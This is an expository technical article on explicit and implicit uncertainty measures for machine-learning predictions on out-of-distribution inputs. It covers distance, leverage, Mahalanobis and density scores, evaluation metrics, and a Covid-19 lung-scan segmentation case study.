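# Explicit and implicit uncertainty measures for machine-learning predictions on out-of-distribution inputs

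## The two kinds of measure and the terms they rest on

A machine-learning model learns from finite data but returns an answer for any input in the right format, even one unlike anything in that data. Uncertainty measures for out-of-distribution inputs are numbers that help a user decide when not to rely on such an answer. They come in two kinds. An explicit measure is a score, separate from the model, that grades how unfamiliar an input is, for instance by its distance to the training data. An implicit measure is the uncertainty in the model's own predictions, as shown by its output probabilities or by disagreement among several models for the same task.

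Chemists meet the problem whenever they screen new compounds. In *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models*, Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues (2017) studied classifiers that predict properties such as toxicity from a molecule's descriptors, which are numbers that summarise its structure. One of their descriptor sets counts how often each of 166 substructures occurs. Suppose a chemist trains a toxicity classifier on these counts for several thousand compounds, then enters a molecule with a ring system that none of them contained. The software still produces 166 counts, but they omit most of what is new about the molecule, and the classifier returns "non-toxic" with probability 0.93.

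The classifier's test-set error rate doesn't help much here because it averages over many molecules. Klingspohn and colleagues point to two situations in which the risk of error for a particular molecule can differ a lot from that average. The molecule may lie far from the training compounds, where the classifier had little to learn from, or close to the decision boundary, where the predicted class switches and toxic and harmless compounds tend to overlap. Either can happen without the other, so a measure that detects remote molecules may miss ambiguous ones.

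### Inputs from elsewhere

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) gives the example of a classifier trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Any image that doesn't show a handwritten digit from 0 to 9 is OOD for this classifier. Training only teaches the network how labels depend on ID images, but in use it has to return probabilities for any image. Even a good-quality input can be OOD. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) describes a network for cats and dogs that receives a picture of a bird, which is a valid sample but belongs to another task.

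The MNIST example describes a region of inputs, which is slightly different from a distribution. A rare molecule can come from the same source as the training set but lie in a region with few examples. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish such outliers from OOD inputs because finding one does not show that the source has changed. Conversely, if a laboratory starts testing only one familiar family of compounds, the distribution shifts even though no single molecule looks unusual.

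Li and colleagues divide shifts into covariate and semantic, as is usual. Under a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the labels still apply, as when cartoon cats replace photographs of cats. A semantic shift introduces classes that the model has never seen, as when a cat-dog classifier receives an airplane. The classifier may well label the cartoon cat correctly, so rejecting it could lose a correct answer, but any label it gives the airplane will be wrong. The molecule with the strange ring is a case of covariate shift, because it is still either toxic or not.

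Researchers also distinguish near OOD inputs, which resemble the known classes in some way, from far OOD inputs, which are more distinct. For a cat-dog classifier, a fox would be near and an airplane far. No agreed distance separates the two, so the near OOD inputs in one benchmark may be harder than those in another.

### Aleatoric, epistemic and distributional uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use two examples to distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. For example, nobody can do better than 50% when predicting the flip of a fair coin. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, which more data can reduce. Someone who knows no Swahili may also give 50% to each answer when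 asked whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail", but could find the answer in a dictionary.

A single probability cannot show which of these sources of uncertainty is present. Four models that each give a molecule a 0.5 chance of being toxic have the same average prediction as four models of which two give 0.02 and two give 0.98. The first four all predict that either outcome is equally likely, whereas the second four disagree because the training data do not determine which of them is right.

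Which uncertainty counts as reducible depends on the setting. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap on one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. Similarly, the toxicity classifier cannot distinguish mirror-image molecules, which can act differently in the body but have identical substructure counts. Such differences are noise for that classifier, but would not be if it had a descriptor for handedness. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, accordingly treat the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty as a modelling convention rather than a property of the data.

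Distributional uncertainty comes from a mismatch between the training data and later inputs. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) treats it as separate from the other two types, partly because it calls for a different response, which is to collect data from the new region. Bayesian work usually counts it as epistemic. *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues, 2023) does too, but lists it separately within that category, because networks that agree perfectly across the whole training domain can still disagree outside it. This uncertainty can therefore stay large even with infinitely many training observations. The chemist would learn almost nothing about the strange ring from a million more ordinary drug molecules. Distributional uncertainty is probably best understood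 as the part of epistemic uncertainty that only data from the new region can reduce.

### One rule and some borderline cases

Explicit and implicit measures differ in where the uncertainty score comes from. An explicit score is computed alongside a predictor that is left unchanged, whereas the predictor itself expresses an implicit score. A measure is explicit if removing whatever produces the score leaves the predictor's answers exactly the same.

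A nearest-neighbour classifier provides both kinds of measure. It finds, for example, the five training molecules most similar to the new one and uses the share that are toxic as its class probability, which is an implicit measure. The average distance to those five molecules is an explicit measure. If all five are toxic but none is similar to the new molecule, the classifier gives a class probability of 1.0, which indicates full confidence, even though the distance is large. Klingspohn and colleagues computed both measures.

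Distance inside a neural network is a less obvious example of an explicit measure. A network turns its input into a series of internal representations, and the numbers in its second-to-last layer make up its feature space. One can record where the training inputs land in that space and measure how far from them a new input lands. The distances depend on the network, so a poorly trained one will give poor distances. The measure is still explicit because comparing the input with the training data is an extra step that leaves the class probabilities unchanged.

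The highest class probability, by contrast, is implicit. A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns raw class scores (logits) into probabilities that sum to one, and the largest of them is available with every prediction without extra computation. It is the weakest implicit measure in the sense that it carries the least information about why a prediction may fail. A toxic/non-toxic classifier must split all its probability between those two classes, even when an input is unlike anything in its training data. Confidence can also grow as inputs move farther from the training data. In a simple logistic classifier without an intercept, doubling every descriptor doubles the raw score, and raising the score from 3 to 6 raises the probability from 0.953 to 0.998.

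*MRI-Based Deep Learning Tools for MGMT Promoter Methylation Detection* relays an example of such misplaced confidence from the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks and a colleague, in which a digit classifier gave its prediction on random noise a probability of 0.91. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce two ordinary test photographs that the image classifier EfficientNet mislabelled as "typewriter keyboard" and "stone wall", with 83% and 88% confidence. Even so, Li and colleagues point out that this simple score tends to match the best methods on standard OOD benchmarks, so it is "weakest" in content rather than in ranking.

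Some networks build distance into the prediction. Gillis and Trappenberg's survey includes DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), which classifies an input by its distance to a central point for each class. DUQ can't make a prediction without that distance, so the measure is implicit. DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) classifies the input in the ordinary way and separately measures how densely training inputs fill the feature space around it. This measure is explicit, although DDU also adapts the network's training to make it more useful.

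*Responsible model deployment via model-agnostic uncertainty learning* describes Risk Advisor, a second model that estimates the uncertainty of a classifier its user cannot open or replace. Under the rule, this score is also explicit because the classifier stays unchanged, even though the score estimates epistemic uncertainty rather than distance itself.

There is a mathematical reason why distance and disagreement often move together. De Mathelin and colleagues give the argument for functions of limited steepness. Suppose that two candidate models, $h_1$ and $h_2$, both fit the training point $x_i$ exactly, and that neither can change by more than $k$ per unit of distance. At a new input $x$ each can have moved by at most $k$ times the distance $d(x, x_i)$ from the value they share at $x_i$, so

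$$|h_1(x) - h_2(x)| \le 2k\,d(x, x_i).$$

With $k = 1$ and a distance of 0.3, the models' predictions differ by at most 0.6. Distance therefore gives an upper bound on disagreement, but only if the distance measure is suitable and $k$ is known. It gives no lower bound, so the models can agree far from the data and still be wrong.

### Other names for the same split

The terms "explicit" and "implicit" are not standard, and chemists speak of novelty detection and confidence estimation. A novelty measure, as Klingspohn and colleagues use the term, uses only the descriptors, not the class labels or the classifier. This is narrower than an explicit measure because it excludes distances in a network's feature space.

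Both are used to define an applicability domain, the region of inputs in which chemists consider a model's predictions reliable. *Role of simple descriptors and applicability domain* (McGuinness, Pan and colleagues, 2018) also lists two ways to define it, outlier detection and estimates of the model's own uncertainty. Its model of how mutations change a protein's melting temperature uses the second, measured as the variance across the decision trees of a random forest. *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations* (Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson, 2026) defines the domain by structural similarity alone and uses a separate uncertainty estimate alongside it, while acknowledging that the field's terminology is inconsistent. "Outside the applicability domain" can therefore mean low structural similarity in one paper and high variance across decision trees in another.

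Vision researchers, including Li and colleagues, tend to divide scores into feature-based ones, which are explicit, and logit-based ones, which are implicit. Disagreement among several networks does not obviously fit either group. *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (2024) instead divides methods into four groups. Its classification-based methods are mostly implicit, while its density-, distance- and reconstruction-based methods are explicit. Reconstruction-based methods use an additional network to compress and rebuild each input, and flag the inputs it rebuilds poorly.

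The closest match comes from surveys of single networks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) calls a method external if additional components quantify the uncertainty and internal if not, and *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) adds a hybrid category for methods with parts of both. Papers still classify borderline methods differently. The evidential-learning survey counts distance-aware networks as internal because it sorts methods by where the score arises. De Mathelin and colleagues sort by what the score measures, so they group DUQ, one such network, with Mahalanobis distance, which is a distance to a mean that allows for how much the data vary in each direction.

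Malinin and Gales use "implicitly" and "explicitly" differently. They say that Bayesian methods model distributional uncertainty implicitly, through uncertainty about the parameters, whereas their own prior networks predict it explicitly. Both are implicit measures under the rule of the unchanged predictor. *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation* uses the words in a third sense, to describe the assumptions that go into a Bayesian model.

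### Four questions a user may have

Much confusion about whether a measure "works" comes from running together four questions. Each needs a different kind of evidence.

| Question | What a tester compares the measure with | Typical figure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the input come from elsewhere? | The input's actual source | AUROC, FPR@95 |
| Is the prediction likely to be wrong? | Whether the prediction was right | AUROC over right and wrong predictions |
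| How large is the likely error? | The size of the error in a numerical prediction | Rank correlation between uncertainty and error |
| Is the stated uncertainty itself reliable? | How often outcomes bear it out | Calibration, coverage |

An input from outside the training distribution can still be classified correctly, as when a model labels a cartoon cat "cat". A molecule on the decision boundary can be familiar and still have an even chance of being misclassified. Li and colleagues argue that feature-based scores measure how unusual the internal representation is and logit-based scores measure uncertainty between the known labels, so neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

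The question about reliability is the easiest to confuse with another. Hosni and colleagues stress that growing uncertainty away from the training data is not a flaw if the errors grow with it. An estimate becomes unreliable when it stops matching the errors. If it rains on half the days for which a weather forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain, the forecasts are reliable, even though they don't tell us whether it will rain on any particular day.

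### AUROC, FPR@95 and calibration

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a score ranks a random OOD input as more suspect than a random ID input. For example, if five familiar molecules have distances of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.60, and four unfamiliar ones have distances of 0.35, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, they form 20 pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar molecule. The unfamiliar molecule has the larger distance in 17 of these pairs (3 + 4 + 5 + 5), so the AUROC is 17/20, or 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank ID inputs as more suspect than OOD inputs. This happened with some classifiers' own confidence in the Risk Advisor experiments, where a neural network and a logistic regression were more confident about OOD inputs than about familiar ones on two data sets. To measure how well a score detects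 wrong predictions, the same calculation uses wrong and right predictions instead of OOD and ID inputs.

AUROC does not depend on how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose a threshold flags 90% of OOD inputs and 5% of ID inputs. With 5,000 inputs of each kind, 4,500 of the 4,750 flagged inputs are OOD. With 100 OOD inputs among 10,000, only 90 of the 585 flagged inputs are OOD. The AUROC is the same in both cases. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) therefore recommends the area under the precision-recall curve when OOD inputs are rare, since it depends on the share of flagged inputs that are OOD.

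FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. If 190 of 200 familiar molecules score below the threshold and 15 of 50 unfamiliar ones do too, FPR@95 is 30%. Detectors with the same AUROC can have very different FPR@95 values. For example, one detector might score 10% of OOD inputs below every ID input and the other 90% above every ID input. Its AUROC is 0.9 and its FPR@95 is 10%. Another might score all OOD inputs above the lowest-scoring 90% of ID inputs but below the remaining 10%. Its AUROC is also 0.9, but its FPR@95 is 100%, because a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs also accepts every OOD input.

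Calibration is how closely a classifier's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a classifier gives each of 50 molecules a 0.8 probability of being toxic, about 40 should turn out toxic; if only 30 do, the classifier is overconfident. Ranking and calibration are independent. A classifier that returns 0.6 for every molecule, in a set where 60% are toxic, is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. Squaring every score in a well-calibrated list does not change the AUROC but makes the scores poorly calibrated.

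For numerical predictions, the check is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals. Hosni and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how strongly molecules act on the enzyme COX-2, with intervals meant to contain 68% of measured values. The intervals contained 69% on a randomly chosen fifth of the data, but 61% on a fifth made up of whole clusters of similar molecules with no close relatives in the training set. This is one split of one data set, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. The average interval grew from 1.35 to 1.49 (about 10%), while the typical error (root-mean-square) grew from 0.74 to 0.93 (about 26%). A chemist who checked only whether the model's uncertainty rose on the unfamiliar molecules would not have noticed that it rose too little.

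## Computing a separate score from the training data

An explicit measure scores a new input by comparing it with the predictor's training data. The user first chooses a representation, which is a list of numbers for each input, and then a rule for calculating how far the new input is from the training inputs or how densely they surround it. A score of 0.60 means little on its own, so the user also scores familiar inputs and checks where the new score falls among theirs.

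A chemist might represent each compound by its 166 substructure counts and score the molecule with the strange ring by its average distance to the three nearest training compounds. The chemist might then reject the molecule if its score exceeds that of 95% of the training compounds. A colleague who made other choices could accept the same molecule. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models*, which covers models of how chemicals disrupt thyroid hormones, finds no universally accepted way to define an applicability domain. About 37% of the models it reviews have no explicit domain.

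### Ranges and leverage

The simplest check is whether each descriptor of the new molecule falls between the lowest and highest values in the training set. For $p$ descriptors, these ranges form a $p$-dimensional box, called the bounding box. The box can contain large empty regions, and it does not account for correlation between descriptors (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012, *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*). If weight and surface area rise together in the training set, a very light molecule with a very large surface area can pass both range checks even though no training molecule resembles it.

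Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the axes to follow the main directions of variation, which gives a tighter box around the training data. The convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains every training point, is tighter still, but it becomes hard to compute as the number of descriptors grows.

Leverage instead measures how far a compound lies from the centre of the training set, relative to how much the descriptors vary. Let $X$ be the matrix with one row per training compound, including a column of ones for the model's intercept, and let $x$ be the matching row for the new compound. Its leverage is

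$$h(x) = x^T (X^T X)^{-1} x.$$

The average leverage of the $n$ training compounds is $(p+1)/n$, and the usual limit is three times that, $h^* = 3(p+1)/n$. With $p = 5$ descriptors and $n = 378$ training compounds, the limit is 18/378, or about 0.048. *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS* (2026), a study of long-lived fluorinated chemicals, combines this limit with the bounding box.

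Neither the range check nor the leverage check can detect a gap in the middle of the training data. Suppose half the training compounds have a descriptor value near 0 and the other half near 10. A compound at 5 is well within the range and at the centre of the data, so its leverage is as low as possible, yet it has no close neighbour in the training set.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

The average distance to the $k$ nearest training points does find such a gap. If $x_{(1)}, \dots, x_{(k)}$ are those points, the score is

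$$\bar d(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} d(x, x_{(j)}).$$

Hosni and colleagues use $k = 3$ and represent each molecule by a Morgan fingerprint, a row of 1,024 bits that record which small groups of neighbouring atoms occur in the molecule. They measure the Tanimoto distance between fingerprints, which is one minus the ratio of the number of bits set in both to the number set in at least one. If one fingerprint has 40 bits set and another has 50, with 30 in common, then 60 are set in at least one and the distance is $1 - 30/60 = 0.5$.

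To decide whether a score is unusually large, they compute the average distance from every training molecule to its own three nearest neighbours in the training set. Suppose these averages have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and that the new molecule scores 0.60. Then

$$z = \frac{0.60 - 0.40}{0.10} = 2.$$

Under a normal distribution, the chance of a value at least this high is about 2.3%. This is below 5%, so the molecule lies outside the domain. The boundary is at $z = 1.645$, or a distance of about 0.56.

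The 5% figure assumes that the training distances are normally distributed. If they have a longer upper tail, the rule will reject more than 5% of familiar molecules. Sahigara and colleagues avoid this assumption by using the 95th percentile of the training distances as the limit. A single limit can still be too strict where the training data are sparse and too loose where they are dense. A later paper, *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain* (Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues, 2013), gives each training compound its own threshold, which depends on the density of the data around it.

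The choice of $k$ matters too. With $k = 1$, one odd training molecule makes everything near it look familiar. A large $k$ makes a molecule from a small but well-studied family look remote, because most of its neighbours come from other families. Hosni and colleagues chose $k = 3$ after a brief trial, mainly because it left most randomly chosen test molecules inside the domain. They wanted to use the rule to check uncertainty estimates, but they did not tune $k$ for that purpose.

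Tanimoto distance always lies between 0 and 1, but ordinary Euclidean distance depends on the units of the descriptors. Fink, Brunsteiner and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Prediction of the Formation of Co-Amorphous Systems*, measured how far pairs of drugs lay from their training data across 34 features. The three pairs they then tested in the laboratory had distances of 74, 89 and 411. If all feature values lay between 0 and 1, two points could be at most $\sqrt{34}$, or about 5.8, apart. A few features with large numerical values therefore probably account for most of the distance.

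### Mahalanobis distance

Rescaling each feature separately deals with units but not with correlation. Mahalanobis distance deals with both. For a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which holds the variance of each feature and how the features vary together, the squared distance is

$$d^2(x) = (x - \mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu).$$

Suppose two uncorrelated features have mean 0 and variances 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are $2^2/4 = 1$ and $2^2/0.25 = 16$. These differ because a deviation of 2 is one standard deviation for the first feature and four for the second. If the data are Gaussian, about 61% of in-distribution points have a larger Mahalanobis distance than (2, 0), and only about 0.03% have a larger one than (0, 2).

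Leverage, $h(x)$, measures the same thing as the Mahalanobis distance, $d(x)$, on a different scale. When the covariance is computed over the $n$ training compounds, $h(x) = (1 + d^2(x))/n$, so a chemist who sets a limit on leverage also sets one on Mahalanobis distance.

In a neural network, the usual version works in feature space and uses the class labels. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of input $x$. The user computes the mean $\mu_c$ of the training features in each class $c$, subtracts from every training input the mean of its own class, and computes one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from what remains. The score of a new input is its squared distance to the nearest class mean:

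$$s(x) = \min_c\, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^T \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c).$$

This amounts to modelling each class as a Gaussian with its own mean and a covariance matrix shared by all classes. Sharing the matrix gives even classes with few examples a usable estimate, but the estimate will be wrong for classes that spread out more or less than average.

### Why distances lose contrast in high dimensions

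A feature space often has around a thousand dimensions, and distances there vary less, relative to their average, than in a low-dimensional space. For Gaussian data in $D$ dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a familiar point from its own mean averages $D$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2D}$. In two dimensions, the average and standard deviation are both 2, so distances vary a lot. In 1,024 dimensions, they are 1,024 and about 45, so nearly all familiar points lie at almost the same distance from their mean.

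Suppose an OOD input deviates by an extra four standard deviations in one direction and is ordinary in every other. This adds 16 to its squared distance. In two dimensions that is eight times the usual variation, so the input stands out, but in 1,024 dimensions it is only about a third of the usual variation, and the input is hard to distinguish from familiar ones. Nearest-neighbour distances have the same problem, because the nearest and farthest training points are almost equally far away when many independent directions contribute to the distance. The problem depends on how many directions vary independently, so a thousand strongly correlated features do less harm than a thousand unrelated ones.

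*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) reports this pattern in a real network. The researchers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and used CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten other classes, as OOD inputs. The OOD images lay clearly farther from the class means than the CIFAR-100 images did in the 120 directions where the features varied most. The two groups looked alike in the remaining directions, which made up much of the total distance, and the AUROC was only 0.75.

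Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data without regard to class:

$$s_{\text{rel}}(x) = \min_c d_c^2(x) - d_0^2(x),$$

where $d_c^2$ is the squared distance to class $c$ and $d_0^2$ the squared distance to the overall Gaussian. Directions that have nothing to do with class contribute about equally to both terms and cancel.

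In a small example, two equally common classes have means of −3 and 3 on one feature, with variance 1 within each class, and both have mean 0 and variance 1 on a second feature. Over all the data, the first feature has variance 10. An OOD input at (0, 0), midway between the classes, has a squared distance of 9 to either class. A familiar input at (3, 4) matches its class mean on the first feature but is extreme on the second, so its squared distance is 16, and the plain score ranks it as more suspect than the OOD input. Subtracting the squared distances to the overall Gaussian, 0 and 16.9, gives relative scores of 9 and −0.9, which correctly rank the OOD input as more suspect.

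On the CIFAR task, the relative version raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81. But when Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a large pre-trained network on CIFAR-100, the relative version did worse than the plain distance, with an AUROC of 0.931 compared with 0.944. They conjecture that fine-tuning had already removed most of the features unrelated to class, which would leave the relative version little to cancel.

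### Normalising the features

The Gaussian model can also fail because some feature vectors are much longer than others. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using a set of OOD images called NINCO. SwinV2-B classified ImageNet more accurately than the other network, a vision transformer (87.1% against 84.5%), but the Mahalanobis score had a higher FPR@95 with SwinV2-B (58.2% against 31.3%).

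They trace the difference to the length, or norm, of the feature vectors. Gaussian features in a thousand dimensions should all have nearly the same norm, for the same reason that distances bunch together. But in SwinV2-B the norms varied widely, both within and between classes. Inputs with long feature vectors got high scores and inputs with short ones got low scores, whether or not they were OOD. This also explains why Mahalanobis detectors often miss plain black or single-colour images, which tend to produce weak activations and therefore short feature vectors.

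A shared covariance matrix misstates distances when classes differ in spread. If two equally common classes have variances of 9 and 1 on some feature, their shared variance is 5. A point 4 units from the mean of the compact class is then 4 standard deviations away by that class's own variance, but only 1.8 by the shared variance.

Müller and Hein's fix is to divide each feature vector by its norm before computing the means and the covariance:

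$$\tilde\phi(x) = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert_2}.$$

Scaling feature vectors to unit length keeps only their direction, so (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8). On their measure of how far the variances of individual classes depart from the shared variance, scaling lowered SwinV2-B's value from 0.26 to 0.12, while the vision transformer, which already fitted the Gaussian model well, stayed at 0.05. They report consistent gains in OOD detection across 44 ImageNet models. After scaling, the score can't detect an OOD input whose features differ from familiar ones only in length, but length was already a poor guide in the networks where the plain score did badly.

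### Density and outlier detectors

A density score drops the assumption that the data form one cloud, or one per class. Kernel density estimation places a small bump on every training point and adds the bumps up. With Gaussian bumps of width $s$, the density at $x$ is

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{n\,(s\sqrt{2\pi})^{p}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2}{2s^2}\right),$$

and a low value means that the input is unfamiliar. Everything hinges on $s$. In the earlier example, with half the training values near 0 and half near 10, a width of 1 makes the density at 5 less than a hundred-thousandth of the density at 0. With a width of 5 the bumps overlap so much that the density at 5 is slightly higher than at 0, and the gap disappears. In high dimensions no width works well unless the data set is enormous, because almost every new point is far from every bump.

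A one-class support vector machine uses the same bumps to draw a boundary around the training data. It computes

$$g(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i K(x, x_i) - \rho,$$

where $K$ is the bump function, and treats $x$ as an outlier if $g(x)$ is negative. Training sets the weights $\alpha_i$ and the offset $\rho$ so that at most a chosen fraction $\nu$ of the training points fall outside. Setting $\nu$ to 0.05 therefore plays the same role as a 95th percentile. Most weights turn out to be zero, and only points on or beyond the boundary keep a positive one, which makes new inputs cheaper to score than with a full density estimate.

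An isolation forest needs neither distances nor densities. It repeatedly picks a feature and a cut-off at random, splits the data there, and counts how many splits it takes to separate a point from all the others. If the training values of a feature lie between 0 and 1 except for one at 10, a random cut between 0 and 10 isolates the odd value on the first try nine times out of ten. Averaging the number of splits $h(x)$ over many random trees, each grown on $m$ training points, gives the score

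$$s(x) = 2^{-\bar h(x)/c(m)},$$

where $c(m)$ is the average number expected for $m$ points, about 10.2 when $m = 256$. A point that needs 10.2 splits scores 0.5, and one that needs only four scores 0.76. Rescaling a feature makes no difference to the result. However, each split looks at one feature at a time, so unusual combinations of ordinary values are harder to isolate.

Generative models can estimate densities for images or text, where bumps around training examples would be hopeless. One common type predicts each part of an input from the parts before it, so that

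$$\log p(x) = \sum_j \log p(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1}).$$

If a model of DNA gives three successive letters probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the sequence has a likelihood of 0.01 and a score, $-\log p(x)$, of 4.6. A high score should indicate an unfamiliar input, but OOD inputs sometimes get higher likelihoods than familiar ones. A more flexible density doesn't necessarily give a better detector. In their CIFAR-100 test, Ren and colleagues replaced the Gaussians with a normalising flow, a generative model that reshapes a simple distribution to fit the data. The AUROC was 0.76, or 0.78 after they subtracted a background model, compared with 0.81 for the relative Mahalanobis distance, which uses only Gaussians.

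Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use diversity instead of density. Their score is based on the effective number of distinct items in a class. This number is 1 if all the class's feature vectors point the same way and $n$ if all $n$ of them are at right angles to each other. An input is novel if adding it to the class raises this number. They weight the result by the classifier's class probabilities, so the score depends partly on implicit uncertainty, although the classifier stays unchanged. Fitting the score on 1% of the ImageNet training images gave an average AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.886 using all of them, so such a score may not need much of the training data.

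Sahigara and colleagues show how much these methods can differ on the same problem. They took a published model that uses five descriptors to predict how strongly a chemical builds up in living organisms, and applied each method to 95 randomly held-out compounds and 108 compounds from another collection. The error gap in the table is the root-mean-square error (in log units) on rejected compounds minus that on accepted ones, so a useful method should have a positive gap.

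| Method | Rejected of 95 held-out | Error gap | Rejected of 108 from elsewhere | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptor ranges | 0 | – | 2 | 1.80 |
| Ranges after PCA | 2 | 0.37 | 3 | 1.53 |
| Mahalanobis distance to the centre | 6 | −0.17 | 5 | 0.16 |
| Five nearest neighbours (Euclidean) | 8 | 0.86 | 13 | 1.34 |
| Convex hull | 22 | −0.05 | 31 | 0.37 |
| Gaussian kernel density | 29 | 0.16 | 46 | 0.37 |

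The convex hull rejected 22 compounds that came from the same source as the training set. Even in five dimensions, much of a data set lies near the surface of its hull, so new compounds often fall just outside. Nearest neighbours look best here, but they lost that advantage on a second model, also with five descriptors. There the same rule rejected only one of the 95 held-out compounds, and the model predicted that one better than the rest. The choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of distance. Mahalanobis distance to the centre rejected between none and 21 of the 95, depending on how Sahigara and colleagues set the threshold.

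### How the representation decides the verdict

All these scores measure how unfamiliar an input is in a particular representation, and the same input can be familiar in one representation and unfamiliar in another. Raw inputs are often the worst representation to use. In a black image of 28 by 28 pixels with a white vertical line one pixel wide, moving the line one pixel to the right changes 56 pixels, while deleting it changes only 28. By pixel distance, the original is therefore closer to a blank image than to an image with the same line slightly shifted.

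Hand-made descriptors can remove such accidents, but they can also omit important features. The 166 counts for the molecule with the strange ring may nearly match those of a training compound, which would make its nearest-neighbour distance close to zero. A Morgan fingerprint records whatever groups of atoms are present, not just those on a fixed list, so the ring would normally change several bits and increase the distance. With the same training set and rule, a chemist could therefore accept the prediction for this molecule when using counts but reject it when using fingerprints.

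Learned features depend on how the network was trained and when training stopped. Before further training on CIFAR-100, the large pre-trained network with which Ren and colleagues reached 0.944 gave the Mahalanobis distance an AUROC of only 0.67. In a network that classifies DNA sequences, however, the AUROC fell from 0.66 early in training to 0.53 at the end, barely better than guessing, even as accuracy on test sequences rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. A more accurate classifier therefore does not necessarily have a better feature space for detecting OOD inputs.

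### Lung scans in the Covid-19 pandemic

Hospitals needed such scores in 2020 and 2021, when networks that mark Covid-19 lesions on chest CT scans worked well on public data but often failed on scans from elsewhere. The errors were hard to spot because lesions are scattered through the lung and a wrong outline can look plausible even to a radiologist. In *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation*, González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022) added a Mahalanobis score to nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation system. They trained nnU-Net on 160 scans from a public competition and kept 39 others as in-distribution test scans.

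The system cuts each scan into overlapping blocks. For every block, González and colleagues took the activations at the end of the encoder, the half of the network that compresses the input, and averaged neighbouring values until fewer than 10,000 numbers remained. They fitted a single Gaussian to these features, since a block has no single class, and computed the distance of each new block to it. A scan's score is the average distance over its blocks, with more weight on the centre of each block. They set a threshold that 95% of the training scans fell within and rejected any scan that scored above it.

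They tested the score on four kinds of OOD input and compared it with six implicit measures, but not with an ensemble. The table shows the AUROC and the share of OOD scans wrongly accepted as in-distribution, both for the distance and for the simplest alternative, the highest class probability.

| OOD scans | Accepted: distance | Accepted: class probability | AUROC: distance | AUROC: class probability |
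|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 scans from two other public data sets | 4% | 84% | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Familiar scans with artificial image faults | 45% | 94% | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Familiar scans rotated, scaled or shifted | 24% | 89% | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| 50 Covid-19 patients at one hospital | 14% | 42% | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 50 patients there without Covid-19 | 18% | 62% | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Scans of the spleen | 7% | 85% | 0.96 | 0.89 |
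| Scans of the colon | 0% | 81% | 0.98 | 0.89 |

The distance score worked best on scans that came from other sources or showed another organ, and worst on scans with artificial faults such as noise and blurring. Many of the faulty scans it accepted were only weakly altered, and the network still segmented a good share of those correctly.

The distance was a much less reliable guide to segmentation quality. It rejected many scans from other sources that the network had segmented well. It also missed familiar scans on which the network had failed because the lesions were small or unusual. At the hospital, scans of patients with and without Covid-19 got similar scores, although the network did significantly worse on scans of those without it. The score may have reflected the hospital's scanners rather than the disease.

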